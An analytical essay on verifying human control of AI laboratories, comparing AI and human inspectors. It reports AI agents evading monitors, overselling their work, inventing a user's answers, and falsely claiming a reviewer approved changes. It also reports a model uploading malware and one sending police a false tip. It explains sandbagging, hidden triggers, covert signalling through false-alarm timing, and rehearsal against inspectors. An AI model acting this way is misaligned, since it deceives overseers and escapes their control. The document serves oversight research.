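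B might have hidden a trigger in the model before the two sides chose it, or the model might be biased towards the company that built it. The model could send information by flagging innocent approvals in weeks chosen according to a code. Three false alarms in a year would look like ordinary mistakes, but there are 22,100 ways to place three alarms in 52 weeks, so their dates could carry about 14 bits, enough to transmit a setting of A's training software to four digits. A bribed employee at A could also send information through an honest model by making a few genuine approvals look suspicious.

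Appeals offer only partial protection. A sees each flag first and can clear it, but the message still gets out if the public ledger shows the date of the successful appeal. If the ledger instead gave only the number of appeals each quarter, three alarms over four quarters would carry about 4 bits, because there are just 20 ways to spread them. A could also stop the inspection if it noticed a strange pattern of false alarms, though B might take that as a sign of guilt.

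Another proposed defence has several models vote and reports only the majority's answer. Suppose one of five models is compromised, and each of the other four wrongly flags an innocent week 5 per cent of the time, independently. The compromised model can decide the outcome only when exactly two of the others raise a flag, which happens in 1.4 per cent of weeks (6 × 0.05² × 0.95²). It could send a false alarm less than once a year on average, and could not choose when. Voting protects much less if three of the models come from the same developer, and it does not protect against the bribed employee, whose records would look suspicious to all five.

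Voting also conflicts with the stricter rule that a report counts as clean only if no inspector objects. Under that rule, a single compromised model could raise an alarm at any time. The rivals could release the majority's answer and pass a minority's objections to a human evaluator, who would investigate them and tell B only if they proved sound. This protects the secrets but requires trusting one more person with them.

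### Flaws that get around the limit

These calculations assume that information leaves only through the verdict. A trusted execution environment is meant to ensure this, but a flaw in the chip could expose everything the inspector had read. If each of A's 300 approvals came to 20,000 tokens, at roughly four characters a token, together they would hold about 190 million bits. A weekly "yes" or "no" reveals at most one bit, so it would take more than three million years to release as much. For A, a small chance of a hardware failure may therefore matter more than any information leaked through the verdicts.

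A would want the machine on its own premises, where nobody else could measure its power use or carry it away. But B would then worry that A had tampered with it to produce a false verdict. Moving the machine to a third party's building would reduce B's worry about tampering but increase A's worry about measurement and theft.

A can limit the damage by giving the machine less information. Ordinary code can compare approval times with start times without receiving the research method, so only the questions about evidence and judgement require the full documents. A training method that was valuable in January may be common knowledge by December, so the rivals could also leave the most sensitive files until then and check times and accounts every week. The weekly checks would still catch a run that nobody had approved, but B might not learn for a year that an approver had been signing without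 reading.

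## How accurately AI systems find violations in large records

An inspector's sensitivity is the share of violations it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of innocent records it flags. A laboratory may approve only a few hundred training runs a year, but checking whether an agent ever started one without approval may require searching millions of agent transcripts. At that scale, even a very low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms.

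### Ten violations in ten million records

Suppose laboratory A's agents produce 10 million records in a year, and 10 of those records show an agent starting a training run without approval. The inspector has a sensitivity of 95 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. On average, it flags 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 of the violations. It also flags 9,999,990 × 0.001, or about 10,000, records that show no violation. Only about one flag in 1,050 is correct.

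A larger share of the same inspector's flags would be correct where violations are common. Among 5,000 records, 2 per cent of which contain violations, it would flag 95 records with violations and about five without, so 95 per cent of its flags would be correct. A high score on such a collection therefore does not show how many flags will be correct when only one record in a million contains a violation.

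A second AI reader could check the flagged records. The table assumes that the second reader has the same error rates as the first, and that a person then spends five minutes on each remaining flag.

| Procedure | Violations flagged, out of 10 | Innocent records flagged | Time for a person to check the flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 9.5 | 10,000 | 21 working weeks |
| A second reader checks the flags, with independent errors | 9.0 | 10 | Under 2 hours |
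| The same, but it repeats a fifth of the first reader's false alarms | 9.0 | 2,000 | 4 working weeks |
| Both read everything, and either can raise a flag | Almost 10 | 20,000 | 42 working weeks |

The second check misses half a violation on average, because the second reader wrongly clears some records that contain violations. It takes very little computing. The first pass would take over eight hours and the second about half a minute, at 20,000 tokens a record and the 400 million tokens a minute that METR asked for at Anthropic. The saving from the second check depends heavily on whether the two readers make different mistakes, and models from different companies often make the same ones.

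The last row corresponds to the strict rule that a report is clean only if neither inspector objects. That rule is practical for 300 approvals, but for 10 million transcripts it would leave a person with most of a year's work or A with 20,000 appeals.

### What Transluce found in real coding sessions

The research organisation Transluce has measured behaviour close to what an inspector would look for. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes how an AI model, Claude Opus 5, searched 8,600 real coding-agent sessions for overselling and monitor evasion. Overselling means that an agent gives the user a falsely favourable picture of its work, and monitor evasion means that it weakens a review or monitoring process without permission. Most of the sessions came from *SWE-chat*, a public collection of sessions by open-source developers, and the rest came from Transluce's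 own work. A case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences.

| | Public sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Severe monitor evasion | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Severe overselling | 1.8% | 0.1% |

Some agents merged changes into a project's main code without authorisation, and some falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. A laboratory that promised human approval could break that promise in much the same way without its managers knowing.

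In a worked example from *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, an agent had to interview a user about a project and write the answers in a file that other agents would treat as settled. The question tool was broken, and all sixteen questions came back with empty replies. The agent invented an answer each time, then saved a list of a dozen or so decisions that the user had never made. An inspector who read only that file would have found detailed evidence of human control, but the transcript showed that the replies were empty.

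Transluce checked the AI's labels in three stages:

1. Another model, Claude Fable, expanded a plain description of each behaviour into a rubric with a decision procedure and worked examples. The researchers reviewed it and rewrote parts by hand.
2. They ran the rubric on 100 random sessions, read cases that it had flagged as severe, and compared its results with a small set of sessions that they had labelled themselves.
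3. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made the best case for innocence in each session flagged as severe, and decided whether to overturn the verdict. The researchers reviewed the disagreements and revised the rubric again.

These checks guard mainly against false alarms. GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed only sessions the first model had flagged as severe, so it could not find violations the first model had missed, and the true rates could be higher than 2 per cent.

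At most one of Transluce's own 3,671 sessions was flagged for severe monitor evasion (reported as 0.0 per cent), so the false-alarm rate on sessions like these was probably not much above 0.1 per cent. The rate may have been higher on the public sessions, which came from many more people and projects.

### Thirteen million tokens and too many choices

A single agent task can now produce more text than anyone will read. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) present software from the UK AI Security Institute for analysing such tasks. They try it on a run in which an agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 had to write a machine-learning paper. The agent launched helper agents 79 times and received 57 messages from a human operator. The agents generated almost 13 million tokens, which would take a person about four months to read full-time.

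Transect puts the whole run on one timeline. Ordinary code extracts facts already in the transcript, such as when the operator sent a message. A language model then labels what the agent was doing at each step, and a reviewer can click from any label to the passage it is based on.

The researchers tested how stable the labels were by having Claude Opus 4.7 label each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times. All five labels agreed for about 82 per cent of outputs. The model is therefore usually consistent, but it could be repeating the same mistakes. Checking whether the labels are right requires comparing them with independent judgements by human experts.

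The model labelled only two of the 580 outputs as forming a hypothesis. The agent may have formed few hypotheses, or the model may have missed some that were formed during other work, because it could give each output only one label. Pilditch and colleagues therefore treat a missing label as weak evidence that the behaviour was absent. An inspector who searches a laboratory's messages and finds no sign of pressure on approvers should likewise treat that result as weak evidence that there was no pressure.

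Their main warning is about the choices left to an analyst who uses AI to read a transcript. The analyst picks the model, the rubric, the size of the passages to label and the statistics to compute from the labels. Each choice may be defensible, but together they can produce a finding that nobody else would reproduce. For example, three models, four rubrics and two passage lengths allow 24 analyses. If A could see all 24 results before choosing one, it would prefer the one with the fewest violations, while B would prefer the one with the most.

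The rivals' signed plan can remove much of this freedom by fixing these choices in advance. This is harder to do for a free investigator, but the investigator could at least log each choice. The sealed environment could also keep the prompts and answers behind every label, as Transect does, until the period for appeals ends.

### Searching for faults that researchers planted

Researchers can't measure what share of the violations in a collection of real records an AI reader found, because nobody knows how many the records contain, so they plant faults themselves. Anthropic's 2025 paper *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* tested three agents this way. One of them, the investigator, questions a model, analyses data and examines the model's internal workings. In one case it worked out that researchers had trained a model to recommend bottled water too often.

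Anthropic also asked the investigator to discover a model's hidden goal, a harder problem that it had earlier set for teams of human researchers. According to Maxim AI's *When AI Snitches*, the investigator succeeded only 10 to 13 per cent of the time with realistic tools and access. Success rose to 42 per cent when another agent pooled the findings of several investigations. Models have improved greatly since 2025, so the low figure is out of date. The gain from pooling may last longer, and it suggests that rivals should pay for several separate investigations before they trust a report of no violations.

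Later tests on models with planted faults showed that auditors' success depends heavily on how the model learned the fault. Auditors found faults more easily when the model had learned them from invented documents than from examples of the behaviour. Training the model to resist auditors made the faults even harder to find.

Those tests looked for faults in a model, whereas an inspector of human control mostly reads logs. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports a newer study of AI models reading other agents' logs. GPT-5 caught about 98 per cent of reward hacking, in which an agent earns a good score without doing the task, but it missed subtle cases. Models caught 71 to 81 per cent of sandbagging, in which an agent deliberately does worse than it could. All the sandbagging cases were artificial, so the rate for real ones could be quite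 different.

The auditors raised three false alarms for every two genuine catches, so 40 per cent of their flags were right. A team of reviewers could work with that rate. But if violations were a thousand times rarer and the error rates stayed the same, there would be about 1,500 false alarms for each genuine catch. The unapproved training runs in the earlier example could easily be that rare.

### Violations that companies missed in their own logs

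A company can hold evidence of an incident for months without noticing it. In July 2026, Anthropic had an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The agent found three. In September, Anthropic reported that the search had missed a batch of transcripts, which the company found in August while gathering files for METR. The batch contained a fourth incident, from January.

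The AI agent had never searched the January transcript. Its search was incomplete even though the company was trying to be thorough, which shows why B needs the inspector's list of unread records.

Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. This result is encouraging and shows that searches on the scale of the earlier example are practical, but it is weaker evidence of sensitivity. A scan with a 47 per cent chance of catching each incident would still catch all four about one time in twenty, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like. Claude also could not find anything in the 98 per cent of transcripts that the first scan had set aside, because it did not review them.

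Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. One type of monitor, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the worst incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository while repeatedly reasoning that it was in a simulation. This reasoning persuaded the monitor too. Anthropic's newer live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught this behaviour. Separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise that the system was real when Anthropic showed them individual results from the incident without the preceding context. An inspector should therefore judge an agent's actions at least once without reading the agent's explanation.

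Less serious violations can also go unnoticed. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes how Claude exploited a software flaw on a server, got around restrictions on data, and submitted a form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world effect.

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a made-up tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police form. It had been inventing and performing tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached an appeal for information about the case. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026), though it may have found the tip before then. The police had treated the tip as spam, and called the delay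 "unacceptable".

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out that Claude's instructions banned logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not sending forms. An AI reader that checked the transcript only against those bans might have found no violation. Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

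OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) describes what the company can learn from fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits, and where each falls short. The difficulties with fixed tests include whether the results carry over to real use and whether models notice that they are being tested. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI admits it cannot yet confidently measure how much its monitoring system misses in open-ended real traffic. OpenAI's latest monitor got a perfect score on a test in which an agent tried to sabotage code changes, but the company still wants more targeted tests before it estimates how much the monitor misses in real use.

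Rivals could estimate how many violations go undetected by comparing the results of two inspectors. Suppose one finds 12 violations, the other finds 10, and 8 appear on both lists. The second inspector found 8 of the first one's 12, so its sensitivity is about two thirds. If the 10 violations it found are two thirds of the total, there are about 15. The two lists together contain 14, so both inspectors missed about one. This estimate is too low if both overlook the same kinds of violation, as models often do.

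### When the inspected party can prepare

Most of these figures measure accuracy on records that nobody wrote to fool the reader. They overstate how accurately an AI inspector would find violations by a laboratory that can study it in advance, because the laboratory can choose which violations to commit and how to record them.

An inspector's overall detection rate does not show whether a laboratory could evade it by choosing which kind of violation to commit. An inspector that catches 95 per cent of violations in a test might have a 95 per cent chance of catching any violation, in which case the laboratory gains nothing by choosing. Or it might always catch 19 of 20 equally common kinds and always miss the other. A laboratory that found out which kind it missed could then break its promise with no risk of detection. Real models probably fall somewhere between these two cases.

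A laboratory without a copy of the inspector also gets only one try at fooling it, with a 5 per cent chance of success. If the laboratory can rehearse on a copy in private, and each attempt has an independent 5 per cent chance, it has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 60 attempts. An inspector that always gives the same answer to the same file would then repeat its mistake in the real inspection. This is a drawback of fixing a model's random choices so that two governments' machines can produce the same result. The governments could reduce this risk by drawing the random numbers only after the inspected side has handed over the hashes of its records.

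The rivals could go further and use a model that did not exist when A handed over the hashes. A could not have tested its records on that model beforehand, and could not rewrite them once the model appeared. New models come out often enough for this to be practical in a yearly inspection. A would still want time to examine the model before it read any secrets, and a file that fooled the old model might also fool the new one.

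Before relying on any figure for the inspector's sensitivity, B should ask how hard anyone has tried to defeat it. The two laboratories could give an independent team a copy of the inspector, several weeks, and a reward for each violation that got past it. The share of the team's violations that the inspector caught would be a better number for B to use than its score on ordinary records, though a laboratory with more time and money might hide violations better than the team did.

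### Which of the five questions AI could answer well

Current systems could best check whether a named person approved each run or change before it began, since this mostly requires comparing times. The main danger is that the record could be fabricated, as the interview answers were. The approval has to come from a system that the agent cannot write to, because otherwise an inspector could read the record correctly and still miss a violation.

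AI inspectors could also judge accurately whether a refusal would have stopped the run, if they combine a list of permissions with a live test. The test needs a capable, persistent agent. Claude found ways around restrictions on real websites, so one failed attempt by a weak agent would show little about what A's best agents could do.

To check whether the person had enough time and skill to assess a proposal, inspectors can use code to measure the time and planted errors to measure the skill. A language model adds little except help in judging how long a particular proposal should take.

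Determining whether the person saw evidence from outside the proposing AI system is harder. A model can usually tell who or what wrote the files she opened, but how she used them is harder to tell. Transect traced 922 occasions on which one agent session opened a file that another had written, and it could not assign a purpose to 558 of them, even though much of what the agents did was on record. A human approver leaves far fewer traces of what she did with a document.

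AI systems would be least accurate at judging whether the person could refuse without suffering for it. The only written evidence may be a single ambiguous message among millions, and searching for such messages produces the most false alarms. Unless the inspector finds a clear threat, it should usually answer "could not determine".

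## AI inspectors compared with human inspectors

People have long inspected their rivals' weapons, and in 2026 outside assessors gained unusual access to AI companies. The experience of both groups gives some idea of what an AI inspector would have to match and what conditions any inspector needs.

### Watching the gate of a missile plant

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. At Votkinsk, in Russia, Soviet workers assembled the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20. American inspectors therefore lived beside the plant from 1988 and watched its exits day and night. They could x-ray containers big enough to hold a banned missile. Soviet inspectors similarly monitored a plant in Utah from outside. A later treaty on long-range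 missiles let the Americans stay at Votkinsk until 2009.

Arms control specialists call this portal monitoring. The inspectors did not need to see the production lines, so most of the plant's secrets stayed protected. They could also tell at once when the other side stopped cooperating. In March 1990, during a dispute over how the Americans should use their new x-ray machine, Soviet officials sent missiles through the gate without a scan while the inspectors watched.

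Inspectors can watch the gate that objects must pass through to leave a site by road, but most human decisions, such as approvals, have no similar checkpoint. The nearest equivalent in the company case is the program that launches training runs. An AI inspector could watch that program continuously, but people would still have to visit the site to check that nobody could start a run any other way.

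### Who has inspected whom

In *Who Watches?* (Uppsala University, 2026), Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues analysed 99 verification mechanisms from 31 arms control agreements, covering 1959 to 2015. They found that pairs of rivals have nearly always inspected each other instead of relying on a third party.

| Type of agreement | The parties inspect each other | A treaty body or outside body inspects |
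|---|---|---|
| Between two parties (61 mechanisms) | 58 | 3 |
| Between several parties (38 mechanisms) | 20 | 18 |

Institutions ran only about a fifth of all the mechanisms but carried out 9 of the 13 challenge inspections, which a party can demand when it suspects another of a violation. They also tended to have access to wider areas, while rivals inspecting each other looked at particular items in more depth.

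An AI inspector that both rivals hire is more like a treaty body than either rival's own team, so two governments might be slow to accept it. The data give only weak support for this prediction. They show what negotiators agreed to, not how well the inspections worked, and those negotiators didn't have the option of an AI inspector. The analysis was also done during a short online research sprint.

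Chennery and colleagues recommend that governments inspect AI laboratories directly for now, while states prepare an international inspectorate. Two competing laboratories could hardly copy the bilateral model, because each would have to let the other's engineers read its research. They therefore need a third-party inspector, human or AI, more than two governments do.

### Human assessors at AI companies

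In early 2026 METR assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. Such a deployment would break a promise of human control even if no manager had decided to break it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) draws on tests of the companies' most capable internal models, the reasoning those models wrote before answering, and information from the companies about how their staff used and monitored AI. METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust against security and monitoring.

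The companies could not veto the public report, and METR considers this a meaningful improvement on some earlier arrangements. But they could redact unpublished information about themselves, and METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also leave the exercise silently, for any reason, until it had approved some of its information for the report.

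If laboratories could leave an assessment without readers knowing, the report would be nearly useless to a rival. Suppose ten laboratories begin an assessment and four have serious problems. If three of those four leave, the report covers seven laboratories, one of which has a serious problem. Readers would put the rate at 14 per cent when it was really 40 per cent. Announcing the participants before the work starts prevents this, and does so equally well for human and AI inspectors.

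OpenAI has agreed to stricter disclosure in a smaller exercise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published on 13 November 2026, sets out the terms on which Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December. They will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking in its models. They can use a handful of models, including at least one internal model, and read selected tests, safety documents and many transcripts. Transluce says this is less access than an employee has. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

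OpenAI approves the individual assessors and decides on each request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI can also request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. Transluce will give the complete findings to an independent safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This helps the board more than a competitor, which would learn the least about OpenAI's unreleased models, its main concern. A pilot of OpenAI's tests also doesn't settle who approves OpenAI's training runs.

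The White House accord that six companies signed on 29 September 2026 asks each to bring in an independent auditor or evaluator to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026). These controls concern what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cyberattacks and biological threats, so an auditor could assess all of them without checking whether a person had approved any training run.

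Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the signatories have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December. By the end of January they are to have minimum internal standards for their controls, and they aim to hold a first compliance review by an independent board committee. They have set no date for the auditors to finish. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO: the giant loophole in the White House AI deal* that the accord also does not specify who is qualified to do the work or what counts as independence. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the gap matters for any mutual promise, because one laboratory could choose a demanding auditor and its rival a lenient one, and both would comply.

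### The two kinds of inspector side by side

| | Human inspectors | An AI inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Hundreds of approvals | Millions of transcripts |
| Cost | High for each page | Low for each page, after a costly set-up |
| Memory | They keep what they learn | An operator can erase it |
| Physical access | They can walk round a site | It needs cameras, sensors or people |
| Interviews | They can meet staff in private | It can put the same questions to everyone |
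| Surprises | They can follow a hunch off the files | It can search only what it can reach |
| Bribery and pressure | Money, threats and friendship | Tampering and hidden instructions |
| Accountability | They can lose a licence or go to prison | Only its makers and operators can |
| Acceptance by rivals | Decades of precedent | Almost none |

### Reading speed and cost

An adult reads English at roughly 240 words a minute, which is about 320 tokens. Matching the 400 million tokens a minute that METR asked for at Anthropic would therefore take

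400,000,000 / 320 = 1.25 million people,

all reading at once. To keep that up around the clock with 40-hour weeks, an inspectorate would need about 5.25 million.

The gap between AI and human inspectors is smaller for the records that matter most. The table below assumes 20,000 tokens per record, an invented price of $5 per million tokens for the AI reader, and $100 an hour for a person. It leaves out the cost of the AI system's reasoning.

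| Job | AI reader | Human readers |
|---|---|---|
| 300 approvals | 1 second, $30 | 8 working weeks, $31,000 |
| 10 million agent transcripts | 8 hours, $1 million | 5,800 working years, $1 billion |

A laboratory that spends billions on computing could easily pay people to read all 300 approvals, and METR's team at Anthropic would have had time to read them three times. AI's reading speed is therefore little reason to use it to inspect a few hundred large training runs. The speed matters much more for searching the transcripts for runs that nobody approved, which no human inspectorate could do.

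People would still have to check what the AI reader flagged. Checking 10,000 false alarms would take 21 working weeks and cost about $83,000, far less than the reading itself. Finding enough people whom both laboratories trust with the files might be harder than paying them.

### What an inspector takes home

In *AI Verification: Infrastructure for Prosperity, Governance, and Peace* (Harack, 2026), Ben Harack, who studies AI governance at Oxford, argues that checks run by software can protect secrets better than human observers can. Inspectors who examine nuclear weapons remember what they see, whereas the code he describes keeps and transmits only what the job requires. Both sides can also read the code down to the last byte and prove that it is correct for its purpose, which they cannot do with a person.

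The argument fits a program that compares two times, but only part of it applies to a language model. Both sides can inspect every number in an open-weight model but still cannot prove how it will judge a message. They can prove how the program around the model behaves, and that program controls where the model's output goes and erases its working memory afterwards. An AI inspector can therefore have Harack's advantage in secrecy, but its judgments are not guaranteed to be correct.

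By a rough calculation, the AI inspector's five answers in the company case release at most 7.9 bits of information. A human inspector who remembers a 3,000-character page about a new training method carries away about 24,000 bits, some 3,000 times as much. She could also choose the most valuable page, and might work for a competitor two years later.

If its protection fails, the machine does worse than a human inspector, because a broken chip could release all 190 million bits of the 300 approvals, far more than a person could recite. Assuming the machine can leak more than its verdict only through a complete breach, it releases less on average than the forgetful human only if the chance of a breach is below about 1 in 8,000. The exact threshold means little, because the calculation measures how much information leaks and not how valuable it is. But it shows that the machine's forgetting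 depends on its hardware, and Harack himself doubts that current sealed processors would withstand a determined attack by the United States or China.

For secrets of that kind, he suggests a data centre that both sides guard together. A state's earlier hash commitments would show whether it has brought the true data. This would reduce the risk, but the guards would again be people. Existing tools may be good enough for companies. Harack describes a demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected each other's code and ran it on private data from several organisations. The participants were cooperating, so the exercise is better evidence that the procedure works than that it resists cheating.

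Wiping an AI inspector's memory after each inspection also has a drawback, because the model can't compare what it sees with what it saw before. A human inspector who returns each year may notice that an approver who used to ask hard questions no longer does, or that a team has moved to another building. The rivals could let the model keep sealed notes between inspections, but the notes would be another target for theft.

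### Visits, interviews and surprises

A human inspector can follow a cable to see where it goes, ask an engineer to open a locked room, or count the people on a night shift. An AI inspector depends on installed cameras and sensors, and the inspected party may control what they show. The ability to inspect a site in person is the clearest human advantage, because omissions are the hardest thing to detect in a set of records.

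Human inspectors have a less clear advantage in interviews. In 2006 the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of experiments with about 25,000 participants, who correctly distinguished lies from truths 54 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given 50. A human inspector should not expect to detect an approver's lies by watching his face. She is more likely to learn something by asking for details that a liar has not prepared, and by comparing several people's accounts. An AI system could do much of this too, and could put identical questions to 500 employees in an afternoon. But an employee who fears her manager has to believe that her answers will stay confidential, and a human inspector who meets her away from the office may find it easier to convince her.

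Human inspectors can also notice things that nobody asked about. Part of their value is that preparing for an inspection can uncover problems, as when Anthropic found its overlooked batch of transcripts while gathering files for METR. But people can miss things they aren't looking for. In a 2013 experiment, 20 of 24 radiologists searching lung scans for nodules failed to see a picture of a gorilla that the researchers had inserted. Inspectors focused on a checklist may miss surprises in the same way, so the rivals should leave them some time with no assigned task.

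### Pressure, blame and acceptance

METR is unusually open about the pressure on human assessors. It acknowledges that its dependence on good relations with AI companies affected the terms of its pilot and smaller decisions. It contested relatively few redactions and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. None of this involved a bribe, and METR stands by its conclusions, but a rival reading the report still wouldn't know what a less friendly assessor would have written.

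An AI inspector has no relationship with the laboratory to protect, although the company that supplies it may hope to sell the laboratory other services. The larger danger is that one act of corruption can affect more inspectors. A laboratory that bribes one of three human inspectors still faces two honest ones, whereas a hidden trigger in a model works in every copy and therefore in every inspection that uses the model.

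In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose safeguards for human auditing, including disclosure of financial ties, standard terms so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditing and the industry. They also want a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, modelled on the one that oversees company auditors in the United States.

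Such a body could not punish an AI system, but it could hold responsible the people who chose, tested and ran it. As long as the sealed files exist, investigators can also run the same model on them again, change one document and see whether the answer changes. They cannot repeat a human inspector's work this way, because they cannot return her to her earlier state of mind. The agreement should therefore say how long the box keeps the files before erasing them, since early deletion protects the laboratory's secrets but destroys evidence about the inspector.

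Whether parties accept an inspector may depend more on who controls it than on whether it is a human or an AI. The parties in the Uppsala data overwhelmingly used their own people. Two governments could do the same by each bringing its own machine, as in the guarded room described earlier, and its own staff to watch both machines. Two companies are more likely to accept a neutral human team using a jointly chosen model, because they already share confidential files with outside accountants and security testers.

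### Whether the inspector is itself a delegation

If B keeps its own people in charge only when an AI inspector reports that people at A are still in control, then an AI system influences how much authority people at B keep. B's leaders may come to accept the inspector's verdicts without examining them, as approvers do with permission prompts. The inspector may also resemble the systems it is checking. If A's agents had begun to avoid human approval, and the inspector shared the tendency behind this, it might overlook it.

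The usual reply to the worry that AI inspectors would take power from people is that people remain in charge of the inspection, because they write the questions, hear appeals, re-check samples and decide what to do about the answers. On this view, an AI inspector is a tool like the x-ray machine at Votkinsk, which did not decide American foreign policy. The comparison works when an AI inspector checks whether an approval came before a run. It is weaker when the inspector decides whether an approver had "enough time", because that is a judgement, not a measurement, and gives the inspector some power over the result.

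Appeals are a weaker safeguard than they seem. In Rinberg's design the AI inspector judges them, so a person would have to hear at least the final stage. More seriously, only a party that the inspector has flagged will appeal. If the inspector wrongly clears A, A has no reason to appeal and B does not know about the mistake.

People therefore also have to re-check records that the inspector has cleared. Suppose two trusted evaluators read a random 60 of the 300 approvals, which would take them about 63 hours in total. If ten of the 300 approvals were wrong, the sample would have a 90 per cent chance of including at least one of them, but if only one were wrong, the chance would be 20 per cent. To guard against automation bias, the evaluators should write down their own answers before they see the inspector's.

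Evaluators checking an AI inspector's work on 10 million transcripts would almost never find a rare violation by re-reading a sample. They could instead plant violations among the transcripts. If the inspector catches all 59 of 59 planted violations, the evaluators can be 95 per cent confident that it catches more than 95 per cent of similar violations. They would still know little about kinds of violation they had not thought of.

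With these checks, B delegates fact-finding but keeps the decision. Its control over the decision depends on the same five conditions as any other human approval, so somebody at B must be free to reject a "yes". A treaty that made B's response automatic would leave nobody with that freedom. Making the agreement predictable therefore conflicts with keeping human judgement in it. The rivals could resolve this by fixing the ordinary response but letting a named official depart from it, with written reasons.

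### Dividing the work

The objection is weaker if human and AI inspectors work together. In Rinberg's arrangement, the box repeats the human evaluator's checks between her visits. For audits of AI companies in general, Brundage and colleagues would similarly combine automated monitoring of things that change quickly, periodic human assessment of things that change slowly (such as safety culture), and extra reviews after major events.

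The longer the evaluator goes between visits, the longer a new, unmonitored system can run before she has a chance to find it. If she comes every 90 days on a known date, a laboratory can start such a system the day after she leaves and shut it down the day before she returns. Unannounced visits at random times remove that safe period, but the laboratory then has to be ready for her at any time and may worry that she will arrive during its most sensitive work.

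Extra reviews can shorten the wait when a change leaves a trace. The box could trigger a new review by the evaluator whenever the hash of the launch program changed or somebody gave an AI agent new permissions. Brundage and colleagues would also attach conditions to each finding, so that it lapses automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. For example, a finding that a refusal would stop a run might lapse when the laboratory replaced its scheduling software. None of these triggers would detect a second data centre that nobody had connected to the box.

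AI can also reduce how much sensitive information human inspectors need to see. When information is too sensitive to show an auditor, Brundage and colleagues suggest having an AI system summarise or analyse it, or letting only part of the audit team read it on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. An evaluator who relies on such summaries needs to see a few randomly chosen passages from the original, as a company board does.

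### How much assurance each arrangement could give

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence they justify, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels.

| Level | What distinguishes it | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and judge mainly particular systems | The best existing practice, recommended as a minimum |
| 2 | Auditors see more unpublished information, rely less on the company's word and examine the company as a whole | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
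| 3 | Auditors take still fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The co-authors include staff of METR, Transluce and Apollo Research, which do such assessments, so they have an interest in greater demand for audits. They nevertheless acknowledge that the upper half of their scale is still a research programme.

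A customer who wants to know whether a chatbot is safe may be satisfied with the second level. A rival, B, is asking about A because it suspects that A might deceive it, so strictly it needs the fourth. A sealed AI inspector and human evaluators could get closer to that level together than either could alone, since hash commitments prevent some later tampering and the evaluators can visit to check whether the files match what is in the building. They would still fall short wherever A could keep activity away from both.

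B does not always need that much. In the example where a rival loses little by being the only one to keep people in charge, B has to be only a little more than half confident in A, and a level 2 audit might convince it. Where the slower side could lose a war, doubts about hidden activity may leave B less confident than it needs to be, even after a clean report. Existing methods are therefore least able to reassure the governments with the strongest reason to want an inspection.
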